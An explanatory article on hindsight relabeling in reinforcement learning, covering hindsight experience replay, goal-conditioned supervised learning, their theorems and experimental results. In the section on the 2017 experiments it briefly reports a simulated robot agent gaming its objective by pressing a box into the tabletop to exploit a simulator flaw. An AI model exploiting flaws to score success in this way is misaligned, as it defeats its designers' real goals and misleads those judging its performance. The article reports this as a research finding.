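# Hindsight relabeling: learning from attempts that missed their goal

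## What does it mean to relabel an attempt that missed its goal?

Hindsight relabeling is a way of training a machine on failed attempts. It takes a recorded attempt, replaces the goal it missed with one it reached, and treats the result as a success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with an example from hockey. A beginner shoots at the net and the puck passes it on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn little more than that those movements do not score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the recording also shows how to hit that other spot. The method is best suited to robotics, where an untrained arm rarely succeeds by chance and every trial takes time, but people who train agents built on language models now use it too.

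### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. A *state* describes the world at one moment. For a robot arm, it includes the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the objects around it. An *action* is what the agent does at one time step, such as moving the gripper two centimeters to the left. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person or other expert produces to show how to do a task.

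A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as input along with the current state, so one trained network can put a mug on a shelf or on a table depending on the goal it receives.

The reward in this line of work is usually *sparse*. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave −1 at every step where the goal was unmet and 0 when it was met, with nothing extra for coming close. A *Q-value* is the expected future reward of taking a given action in a given state while pursuing a given goal. With these rewards, and ignoring the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards, the Q-value is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

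*Off-policy learning* means learning about one way of acting from data that another way of acting produced. This data can include human demonstrations, according to Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Behavioral cloning* uses no rewards and trains the policy by supervised learning to repeat the actions in recorded trajectories.

### A mug that ends on the table

Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control to show it how to move a mug from a drying rack to a shelf. The arm lifts the mug toward the shelf but stops short, and at the fiftieth and last step the mug comes to rest on the table. Here is the record before and after relabeling.

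| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Mug in the rack | Mug in the rack |
| Actions | 50 arm movements | The same 50 arm movements |
| Final state | Mug on the table | Mug on the table |
| Goal | Mug on the shelf | Mug on the table |
| Reward | −1 at all 50 steps | −1 at the first 49 steps, 0 at the last |

"Mug on the shelf" is the commanded goal, the one the demonstrator was pursuing. "Mug on the table" is the achieved goal, and once it is in the goal row it is also the relabeled goal. Software for this kind of research stores the commanded and achieved goals separately. In the simulated robot tasks that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, every observation has one field for the desired goal and another for the achieved goal, and the reward function accepts any goal as input. To relabel an attempt, a programmer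 copies the achieved goal into the desired-goal field and runs the reward function again.

A learner that learns from reward gets almost nothing from the left-hand column, because an arm that never moved would also receive fifty entries of −1. The right-hand column contains a success. Only the goal and the reward have changed, so everything in it about the physical world is still true, including that these movements put the mug on the table from this starting state.

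Relabeling removes the fact that someone wanted the mug on the shelf. Nobody could tell the right-hand column from the record of a person who set out to put a mug on the table and did so. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that the idea is to "pretend that we wanted to achieve this goal to begin with". Hindsight experience replay keeps an unrelabeled copy of each attempt alongside the relabeled ones, so the original goal stays in the data, but other methods keep only the new label.

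How much it matters to lose the original goal depends on who chose it. When a robot practices alone, a program often picks its goals at random, so forgetting the goal of a given attempt loses little information. When a person tries to put a mug on the shelf, the goal is some evidence of where people like their mugs, and relabeling discards that evidence.

The other thing that decides what survives is the *goal map*, the function that says which goal a given state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined a goal *g* by a test *f_g* that returns 1 for states that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, and assumed a map *m* from states to goals such that, for every state *s*,

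*f_m(s)*(*s*) = 1.

This condition means that the map always assigns a state a goal that the state satisfies, so relabeling with the map is always truthful. But the map also determines which features of the outcome count. In their robot tasks, *m* returned only the object's position. Such a map would return the same goal for the mug whether it stood upright, lay on its side or had lost its handle.

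A state can also satisfy many goals at once, in which case there is no single answer to what the attempt achieved, and someone has to choose among them. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, built a test with 512 possible goals from a video game. One frame of the game satisfies three of these goals: owning a stone pickaxe, holding five pieces of wood and standing with a furnace to the right. The mug on the table is likewise out of the rack, within reach of a seated person and off the shelf.

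### Why the swap is legitimate

Changing the goal on a record after the event sounds like tampering with the data. The defense is that the goal influences the agent's actions but has no influence on how the world responds to them. When the gripper opens over the table, the mug comes down in the same way whatever the operator had in mind. For a goal-conditioned policy π, the probability of a whole trajectory τ under goal *g* is a product of three kinds of term:

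*p*(τ | *g*) = *p*(*s*₀) · ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*) · *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The probability of an attempt is the product of the chance of the starting state, the chance that the policy picks each action, and the chance that the world moves to each next state. Only the policy's choice of actions depends on the goal, so each recorded step from a state through an action to the next state is a valid sample of how the world behaves, whatever the goal. Relabeling does change how typical the actions are. If a robot tried to put a mug on a shelf but left it on the table, a policy with the table as its goal would be unlikely to start by raising the mug to shelf height. Relabeled data is therefore off-policy, and more so than usual. Plappert and colleagues point out that off-policy data normally comes from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas here the goal is also different.

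The observation goes back to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, credit that paper with first showing that a step taken on the way to one goal can serve as data for any other, provided the learner can work out the reward for the other goal. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG learning, stores for each situation *s*, action *a* and goal *g* an estimate of the number of steps still needed, DG(*s*, *a*, *g*). After a step that lands in situation *s*′, it revises the estimate:

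DG(*s*, *a*, *g*) ← (1 − α) · DG(*s*, *a*, *g*) + α · (1 + min DG(*s*′, *a*′, *g*))

The minimum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and α sets how fast new evidence displaces old. The new estimate blends the old one with one step plus the lowest estimate from *s*′. The goal only determines which table entry to revise. Kaelbling describes it as "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes" in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*.

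So Kaelbling had the algorithm revise the entries for all goals after every step, whichever goal the agent was seeking. When a delivery robot passes the stairs on its way from the mail room to an office, it uses that one step to improve its estimate of the distance to every room in the building. The extra revisions help only when the destination changes. With changing goals, the method needed about a tenth as much data as conventional Q-learning, but it required more computation, which grew with the number of possible goals.

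Kaelbling's updates cover both the goals an attempt reached and those it missed. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk is a success for "walk to the dentist" and a failure for "walk to the office", and if it crosses a road that leads to the gym, it is also of some use for learning to get there. Most later methods relabel each attempt with only a few goals, which takes far less computation than using every goal. They favor achieved goals because these guarantee at least one good reward.

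The argument fails if the command itself changes the world, for example if a helper overhears "shelf" and clears a space there. It also applies only to individual steps. It doesn't cover choosing the goal after seeing how the attempt turned out, which introduces a separate bias when outcomes depend partly on luck.

### What a learner does with the new record

One way to use the relabeled mug record is to recompute the rewards and learn Q-values from them, as hindsight experience replay does. The learner can now work backward from the reward of 0 at the fiftieth step. Each earlier step has a reward of -1, so carrying the mug straight from the rack to the table will earn a higher total than this attempt, which detoured toward the shelf.

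Another option is to copy the actions. Ghosh and colleagues treat any trajectory as a successful demonstration of how to reach the state it actually reaches, and train by behavioral cloning, without Q-values. Their policy would learn all fifty movements, including the detour, as a way to get a mug onto a table. They don't count the detour as a fault because they define success by whether the goal holds at the end of the attempt, regardless of how long it took.

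Many recent robots take their goals as sentences, and for them relabeling means rewriting the instruction. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take camera images and a written command as input and output arm movements. In one attempt, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. No simple function can turn a state into a sentence, so a second model generated the instruction "put the tape in the bowl" from the video. The program, model or person that does this job is called the relabeler. Once the instruction has been rewritten, the learner must still either score the attempt against it or copy the attempt. Xu and colleagues scored it.

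### A true label and a wanted goal

Looking at the recording can settle whether the label "put the mug on the table" is true of it, but not whether training on that label helps the person who wanted the mug on the shelf. The literature offers precise tests of whether a label is true. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels the failed runs of language-model agents, calls a new goal valid if the observations in the run support every factual claim the goal implies and if two separate language models, acting as judges, are each confident enough that the run accomplishes it. Neither condition tests whether anyone would have requested that goal.

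When goals are sentences, it is hard to ensure that the new label is true. Xu and colleagues found that a relabeling model that has to describe a robot's attempt will usually produce some instruction, even when the arm only moved by accident. A policy trained on such a label learns a false connection between words and movements, so Xu and colleagues let the relabeling model answer that nothing happened.

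An accurate label can be useful to the designer even when nobody wanted the goal it names. In OpenAI's account, the hope is that a system that keeps learning to reach whatever it reaches will eventually be able to reach any goal, including the ones people want. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' robot initially never managed to close a microwave door, and the relabeler gave its failed attempts instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open". The second is the opposite of what the designers wanted. Yet with these examples in the training data, the robot learned to close the door in most of its attempts, while its success rate stayed at zero with the same training but no relabeling. They suspect that it had learned about doors and microwaves along the way, though this is a hypothesis about a single task.

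A new label can also do harm even when it is true. Suppose the arm had swept a glass onto the floor just before the mug came to rest. A goal map that depends only on the mug still returns "mug on the table", so the record now counts as a good example of how to put a mug there. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) makes a related criticism of the reward implicit in relabeling with the final state. That reward penalizes an attempt without limit for ending anywhere but at the goal and ignores everything else, and the paper says it is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

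Eysenbach and colleagues' main result is a proof that the best way to relabel a trajectory is by inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from the demonstrator's behavior what reward they were pursuing. With the all-or-nothing reward, the inferred goal is always the final state. In the mug example, we would infer with certainty that the person meant to put the mug on the table, because under that reward someone who wanted it on the shelf could never have produced the recording.

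## How does hindsight experience replay learn from failures?

Hindsight experience replay (HER) is an addition to off-policy algorithms that train on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience. HER adds copies of each experience to the buffer with different goals attached, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### The algorithm

The buffer holds *transitions*. Each one records a state, an action, the reward, the next state and the goal. In the version that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, training repeats five steps:

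1. Draw a commanded goal *g* and a starting state.
2. Run an attempt at *g* with the current policy, and add some randomness so that the agent tries new actions.
3. Store each transition with *g* and its reward, which is 0 if the next state satisfies *g* and −1 otherwise.
4. For each transition, choose one or more extra goals *g*′, usually from those that the same attempt achieved. Recompute the reward for each *g*′ and store another copy of the transition with the new goal and reward.
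5. Draw random batches from the buffer and update the Q-values.

The update in the last step is ordinary Q-learning with the goal as an extra input. For a transition from state *s* to state *s*′, it moves *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) toward the target

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *g*)

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which was 0.98 in the 2017 experiments. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted best value available from the next state, for the same goal. The update is the same for commanded and relabeled goals.

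A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a program can't check every action to find the one with the highest Q-value. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a second network, the policy, to propose that action. Training alternated between 16 attempts of 50 steps each and 40 updates on batches of 128 transitions. The arm moved at random in a fifth of its steps and followed the policy with a little noise in the rest.

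### A corridor worked by hand

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It can step left or right and has five steps. Its commanded goal is cell 5, which it can reach only by going right every time. An agent that picks directions at random does this once in 32 attempts on average. On its first attempt, the agent goes right, left, right, right, right, and ends in cell 3. All five rewards are −1 for the commanded goal, but if the goal is changed to cell 3, the last reward becomes 0.

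Suppose every Q-value starts at −5, the worst total an attempt can earn, and never falls below that. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the discount and stop counting once the agent reaches the goal. Each pass through the record replaces the old values, using only the values from the pass before. With cell 3 as the goal, the Q-values develop like this:

| Action | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
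|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1 | −5 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right from cell 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Left from cell 1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −3 |

The first pass sets the value of the final step to its reward, 0. The second sets the value of the step before it to −1 plus that 0, and each later pass extends the values one step further back, until they reach the start. By the fourth pass, going right from cell 1 is worth −1 and going left is worth −3, so a policy that picks the action with the highest value will skip the detour in the recording.

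Value also spreads backward in this way in the full algorithm. DDPG computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network, and Plappert and colleagues explain that each refresh of the copy carries information about rewards back only one step. They often found that learning speed early in training was proportional to how frequently they refreshed the copy, but refreshing it too often made training unstable.

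The Q-values for cell 5, the commanded goal, are all still −5. Suppose a later attempt starts in cell 3, with cell 0 as its commanded goal, but wanders right to cell 5. Relabeling this attempt with cell 5 as its goal sets the value of going right to 0 in cell 4 and, one pass later, to −1 in cell 3. The buffer still holds the unrelabeled copy of the first attempt, which has cell 5 as its goal and ends with a step into cell 3. Replaying that copy sets the value of going right to −2 in cell 2, then −3 in cell 1 and −4 in cell 0. The table now contains a complete route from cell 0 to cell 5, although no attempt has followed that route and the agent has never reached cell 5 when it was the commanded goal.

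A neural network can also generalize between goals, which a table can't. The table has separate entries for each goal, whereas a network takes the goal's position as an input, so training on one goal changes its output for similar ones. If going right was best for cells 1, 2 and 3, the network will probably favor going right for cell 5 too, even before any attempt has reached it. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that HER with such a network can learn to reach a goal it never observed in training. This depends on the new goal resembling the old ones. If cell 4 held a locked door and the key lay to the left, the same generalization would send the agent the wrong way.

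### What the 2017 experiments found

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a toy problem. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary learner will almost never see a reward other than −1. A deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning) solved the problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. They argue that bonuses for visiting new states would not help because there are too many states. But the problem suits HER unusually well. The right action is always to flip a bit that differs from the goal, so what the network learns from one goal applies to every other. They acknowledge that a reward for getting closer to the goal would also solve the problem.

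The main tests used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, it had to lift a box to a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 centimeters of the target, or 20 centimeters for sliding. DDPG alone solved none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

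To train HER on pick-and-place, though, the team recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training attempts from there, because they couldn't train any successful policy otherwise. They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table.

In the pushing task, the agent exploited a flaw in the simulator by pressing the box into the tabletop so that the simulated contact forces pushed it out onto the target. The team added a penalty for this. Relabeling could not have detected the problem because the goal map returned only the box's position, so a box squeezed out of the table counted the same as one pushed across it.

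**Choosing the goals.** *Hindsight Experience Replay* compared four ways of picking the extra goals. All but the first have a setting *k*, the number of relabeled copies for each original transition.

| Strategy | Source of the extra goals |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the attempt |
| Future | *k* random states from later in the same attempt |
| Episode | *k* random states from anywhere in the same attempt |
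| Random | *k* random states from all of training so far |

Every strategy except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only the future strategy also solved sliding almost perfectly, and it worked best with *k* at 4 or 8. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve. This makes sense, since a step toward the table is much better evidence about how to reach the table than about how to reach a place the arm has already left.

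Performance fell when *k* rose above 8, because too little of the buffer still had its original goals. One copy in five keeps its original goal when *k* is 4, one in nine when *k* is 8, and one in seventeen when *k* is 16. So even when nearly every attempt fails, training needs a fair share of data with the original goals.

**Training for a single goal.** HER also far outperformed DDPG alone when every attempt had the same commanded goal. But the agent learned faster when the commanded goals varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

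**Rewards for getting closer.** A common alternative to sparse rewards is a *shaped* reward, which gives partial credit for progress. The team tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target, but DDPG failed on all three tasks with each of them, whether or not it used HER. They suggest that these rewards differ too much from the actual success condition, and that penalizing wrong moves discourages exploration; in some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

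That result depended on the setup. When Plappert and colleagues repeated the comparison on similar tasks in 2018, HER did learn from distance-based rewards, though less well than from sparse ones. They think a Q-network can separate success from failure more easily than it can learn an exact function of distances and rotations. They add that a distance reward favors heading straight for the target, even when getting a firm grip first would be better. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that sparse rewards of −1 and 0 work significantly better than 0 and 1, although the two differ only by a constant.

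Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested the pick-and-place policy on a real arm without further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image at the start of each trial. The policy ran in the simulator from that estimate, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles. It succeeded in two of five trials because it had trained on exact positions and could not handle small errors in the estimate. After the team retrained it with random errors of about a centimeter in its observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials is a small sample, and since the policy responded to the simulated box, the trials don't show whether it could recover if the real one slipped.

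### Relabeling without Q-values

HER works with learners that can use one transition at a time. *Policy gradient* methods, another large family, adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good rewards follow them. They average over the attempts that the current policy would make for a given goal. Relabeled attempts are off-policy, so they distort this average.

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, correct for this with *importance sampling*, a standard way of reweighting data from one source so that its averages match those of another. They multiply each reward by how much more or less likely the preceding actions are under the relabeled goal *g*′ than under the commanded goal *g*. For a reward at step *t*, the weight is

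*w*ₜ = ∏ₖ π(*a*ₖ | *s*ₖ, *g*′) / π(*a*ₖ | *s*ₖ, *g*)

with one factor for every action before step *t*. The terms for how the world responds cancel, so the learner needs no model of the world, only its own policy's probabilities.

Rauber and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate is correct on average, but each weight is a product of many ratios and can become extremely small or large. If each action in a 50-step attempt is 0.8 times as likely under the new goal, the final weight is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, and the attempt has almost no effect. If each action is 1.25 times as likely, the weight is about 70,000 and the attempt dominates its batch. The estimate can therefore vary widely from batch to batch. In preliminary experiments, it made learning unstable, probably for this reason.

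To fix this, they divided each weight by the total weight across the batch, so that no single attempt can have a weight above 1. This makes learning steadier but introduces some bias, which disappears as the batch grows. On a 16-bit version of the flipping problem, the method learned reliably, while the same kind of learner without hindsight did no better than chance. On a pushing task with a simulated arm, its average score over training was 13.2, compared with 4.4 without hindsight.

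The policy gradient method had mixed results against HER. On the pushing task, it did far better than a deep Q-network with HER, which learned nothing, although Rauber and colleagues expect that more careful tuning would have fixed this. HER did clearly better in a maze of four rooms and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers conclude that choosing between the two methods takes experimentation.

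HER does not use importance sampling weights. Plappert and colleagues considered using them to correct the bias from choosing goals after an attempt, but expected the variance to be too high for this to be practical.

### The implicit curriculum and its limit

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe HER as an *implicit curriculum* because the relabeled goals progress from easy to hard without anyone designing the sequence. An untrained policy moves randomly and achieves easy goals, so the first relabeled goals are easy. As the policy improves, it reaches more difficult states, and these become the next relabeled goals.

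But the sequence doesn't necessarily lead to the commanded goals. If every attempt in the corridor starts in cell 0, the chance of reaching the far end by luck halves with each added cell. With twenty cells to cross in twenty steps, it is about one in a million. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with HER must still come across a goal, or something similar enough, before it can learn about it. In one of their experiments, the agent had to lift a box to a set height. As they raised the height, HER stopped solving the task in a reasonable time. They list three kinds of task on which HER fails if it explores only by randomly varying its actions: pick-and-place with every target in the air, stacking blocks, and mazes.

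*Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) notes, for example, that an untrained arm in the pick-and-place task hardly ever grasps the object, so most of the relabeled goals lie on the table. The agent gets many examples of moving a box across the table but almost none of lifting it. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the three original arm tasks without the recorded grasp, HER failed every time on one of them, while a method that added demonstrations did significantly better.

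Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, give a formula that captures both why practice on achieved goals can help and when it stops helping. They assume that a policy performs similarly on similar goals, with a constant *L* limiting how fast its performance can change from one goal to another. They then prove that

*V*(commanded goals) ≥ *V*(practiced goals) − *L* · *D*

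where *V* is the policy's expected total reward on a set of goals and *D* is the distance between the two sets. When the practiced goals lie close to the commanded ones, doing well on the first guarantees doing nearly as well on the second. When they lie far apart, the bound is so low that it guarantees nothing, and a policy can be excellent at everything it has practiced and useless for what the designer wants.

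More relabeling can't close such a gap by itself, because it only changes what the agent learns from attempts already in the buffer. To get new kinds of attempts, Pitis and colleagues have the agent pursue goals it has achieved only rarely, which pushes it toward the edge of what it can do. On mazes and block stacking, this needed less than a tenth as much experience as the best earlier method. Ren and colleagues have the agent pursue achieved goals that are both reachable and likely to lead toward the target. In *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Lyu and Sato (2024) add reversed copies of each transition to the buffer. An agent can retrace its steps in a simple maze, so a walk from one place to another also provides data about the way back.

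### What newer methods change

Recent work mostly keeps HER and changes how much a learner gets out of each attempt. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, add two terms to the policy's training. Their policy maximizes

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) + α · log π(*a* | *s*, *g*′) − β · KL(prior ‖ π)

averaged over the data. The first term is the usual Q-value. The term with α is behavioral cloning on relabeled attempts. The term with β concerns the commanded goal. It takes the places an attempt passed through, asks a slightly older copy of the policy what it would do to reach each of them, and averages the answers into a "prior". KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy is from that prior.

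In the mug example, a robot whose goal is the shelf favors actions that would take the mug to places the mug has already been, which helps if some of those places are on the way to the shelf. Lei and colleagues found that this term contributed more than the cloning. Of the methods they plotted in a simulated maze, only theirs made attempts that reached the distant corner containing the commanded goals, so it may ease the limit on HER's curriculum as well as speed up learning.

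They report these average success rates, in percent, on three simulated tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the off-policy algorithm on which they built GCHR.

| Method | Pushing | Pick-and-place | Positioning a robot hand's fingertips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with HER | 10.2 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| SAC with HER | 9.4 | 10.8 | 17.6 |
| GCHR | 60.5 | 35.4 | 75.5 |

These don't appear to be final success rates. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHR reaches 99.5% on pushing after training, and HER solved a very similar task almost perfectly in 2017. GCHR's advantage looks smaller when measured by learning speed. To succeed at pushing 45% of the time, GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples, while DDPG with HER needed more than 6,000, or about 1.5 times as many. GCHR remained unreliable on the hardest tasks, such as turning a block in the hand around several axes.

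In part of the theory behind GCHR, Lei and colleagues assume that an agent can get from any state that satisfies a goal to any other state that satisfies it. This is reasonable for a robot that arrives at the right spot facing the wrong way, since it can turn around. It is false if the goal is to get a mug onto the table and the mug arrives broken, because the robot can't then reach the state the designer intended, with the mug intact.

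Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, replace the implicit curriculum with an explicit one. They give each stored attempt a score,

*F* = diversity + λ · quality

Diversity measures how much the achieved goals vary within an attempt, and quality measures how close the attempt ended to its commanded goal. The weight λ starts at 0.1 and grows during training, faster when the agent succeeds often. A second network learns from these scores which attempts to replay. The agent trains on a wide range of outcomes early on, then concentrates on attempts that nearly reached their commanded goals. Wang and colleagues report faster learning and higher final success than earlier replay methods on simulated manipulation tasks.

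Matthews and colleagues return to Kaelbling's idea of learning about every goal from every step. Their network outputs Q-values for all goals at once, which makes training only 34% slower than learning about a single goal. Relabeling each transition separately for all 512 goals in their video game would be 264 times slower than their method. In this game, HER improved the base algorithm only marginally, while updating every goal helped much more. In a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better than updating every goal. The all-goals network also did worse on many easy goals, apparently because it has to spread its capacity over all of them. It can only handle a finite list of goals.

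Matthews and colleagues got better results by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the all-goals one. When trained alone, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal. The all-goals network learned a rough method from attempts at other goals that had happened to find coal, and this produced enough successes for the ordinary network to learn the task well. Learning still required a few of these accidental finds to begin.

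## Can a relabeled attempt be copied as if an expert had made it?

Hindsight experience replay usually needs four networks to work well together: a policy, a Q-network and a slowly changing copy of each. Behavioral cloning needs only a policy and a set of good examples, but the examples usually have to come from an expert. Ghosh and colleagues argued that relabeling removes the need for an expert, because an agent can copy its own relabeled attempts. They called this method goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL).

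### Turning one attempt into a data set

The policy in GCSL, π(*a* | *s*, *g*, *h*), gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*, for a goal *g* and a horizon *h*, which is the number of steps left. After an attempt of *T* steps, the program builds a training example from every pair of an earlier state and a later one:

*D* = {(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *g* = *s*ₜ₊ₕ, *h*)}, for all *t* and *h* above 0 with *t* + *h* ≤ *T*

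In other words, whatever the agent did at time *t* counts as the right way to be in state *s*ₜ₊ₕ exactly *h* steps later. An attempt with 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average over *D* of log π(*a* | *s*, *g*, *h*)

which is the usual cloning objective: make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The agent draws a new commanded goal, attempts it with the updated policy, adds the relabeled examples to the old ones and trains again on the whole collection.

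The commanded goal affects only how the agent acts while collecting data. Training never uses it, so no step of the loop compares what the agent achieved with what it was supposed to achieve. Hindsight experience replay does make that comparison.

### Arriving on time versus arriving quickly

Whether an attempt is optimal for its final state depends on the objective. Ghosh and colleagues chose this one:

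*J*(π) = the probability that *s*_T = *g*, averaged over commanded goals

Only the state at the last step counts, so no policy could have done better than an attempt that ended in the right state.

In the corridor from the previous section, the agent went from cell 0 to cell 3 by moving right, left, right, right, right. This route is perfect if the objective is to be in cell 3 after five steps, but if the objective is to get there quickly, the step to the left is a mistake. Q-learning corrected this mistake by comparing values. Cloning has no values to compare, so it copies the left step as if an expert had made it.

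How much this matters depends on whether the policy takes the horizon, the number of steps remaining, as an input. Relabeled with cell 3 as the goal, the attempt gives two examples that start in cell 1: go left with four steps remaining, and go right with two remaining. A policy with the horizon as an input can distinguish them. Starting from cell 0 with three steps remaining, it will even take the direct route to cell 3, because the last three steps of the attempt followed that route. A policy without the horizon has one example of each direction in cell 1, so it will pick each half of the time. Its trip from cell 0 to cell 3 takes five steps on average, while the direct route takes three.

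Ghosh and colleagues left the horizon out in most of their experiments. Including it sped up learning on some tasks but made exploration worse on others, such as pushing a block. They acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout routes, but the routes they observed were fairly direct. They suspect that a network that has to handle every horizon at once tends toward consistent movement. They also defend the objective itself, because an agent that doesn't have to minimize time can choose a safe path over a short but risky one.

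### Two theorems

Ghosh and colleagues' first theorem connects the cloning objective to the agent's real chance of success. For the proof, they assume that a single older policy collected the data and that every relabeled goal is the final state of its attempt. Let *J*_GCSL(π) be the expected total of the log-probabilities that π gives to the recorded actions, and let α be the largest difference between π and the older policy in any situation, measured by how much probability they assign differently. Then

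*J*(π) ≥ *J*_GCSL(π) − 4*T*(*T* − 1)α² + *C*

where *C* does not depend on π. So better cloning raises a floor under the success rate, provided the policy stays close to the one that collected the data.

The proof starts with only the attempts that reached their commanded goals. Making their actions more probable is a standard way to improve a policy, and earlier theorems bound its possible error. GCSL also trains on the attempts that missed. Each of these adds a log-probability, which is never positive, so the total over all attempts is a lower bound on the total over the successful ones. The bound tightens when few attempts miss their goals, or when those that miss closely resemble those that succeed.

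The bound is weak for long tasks. With 50 steps, 4*T*(*T* − 1) is 9,800, so a policy that differs from the old one by just 0.01 has a penalty of 0.98, almost the whole range of a probability. A higher lower bound also doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. In the simple case below, one rises while the other falls.

The second theorem is stronger but applies only to deterministic worlds, in which each action in a given state always has the same result. It also requires that the policy collecting the data give every action some chance in every state. If a policy differs from the best possible GCSL policy by at most ε everywhere, then

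*J*(best policy) − *J*(π) < ε*T*

An ε of 0.001 over 50 steps leads to a loss of less than five percentage points. Under these conditions, one sufficiently varied data set is enough, so the agent doesn't need to collect new data with each improved policy.

In a deterministic world, if an example in the data shows an action leading to the goal in the remaining time, the goal is still within reach after that action. The next action also comes from an example that reached the goal, so it keeps the goal within reach too, and so on until time runs out. This argument requires the policy to know how much time remains. It also requires the world to be deterministic, because otherwise an action that led to the goal once may lead somewhere else the next time.

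### How well it worked

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in a video game, opening a cabinet door, and turning a valve with a robotic claw. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, and the researchers measured how far from the goal it ended. They compared GCSL with two established methods. One was HER combined with TD3, an improved version of the DDPG algorithm from the previous section. The other was PPO, a policy gradient method that does not relabel.

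GCSL matched or beat both PPO and TD3 with HER on every task except the door, where PPO was slightly ahead. It won by a wide margin on pushing and on the claw. Its results also varied less than those of TD3 with HER across nine combinations of network size and training frequency.

Cloning also made it easy to add expert data. The team gave both methods 200 expert demonstrations of the pushing task. GCSL added them to its collection and learned faster than it had without them. TD3 with HER needed a special procedure to prepare its Q-values, and still hardly improved on a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

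In further tests, GCSL learned much more slowly when its data came only from random actions, so collecting new data mattered in practice even though the second theorem doesn't require it. GCSL also did worse when the goals in its examples were never more than three steps ahead. Like HER, GCSL relies on random variation to find new states.

### When one goal's data teaches another

The trouble begins when different goals call for different actions in the same state. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analyzed GCSL and similar methods as two steps in sequence. Suppose that a policy β(*a* | *s*, *g*) collected the data. Relabeling throws away the commanded goals, so the learner first averages over them:

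β(*a* | *s*) = Σ *p*(*g* | *s*) · β(*a* | *s*, *g*)

The sum runs over the goals, and *p*(*g* | *s*) is how often *g* was the commanded goal when the agent was in state *s*. The learner then reweights this average separately for each goal:

π(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) · β(*a* | *s*)

Here *Q* measures how likely the action is to lead to *g* if the agent then follows the averaged policy. The second formula is Bayes' rule. An action's share of the examples labeled *g* depends on how common the action was in the pool and how often it led to *g*.

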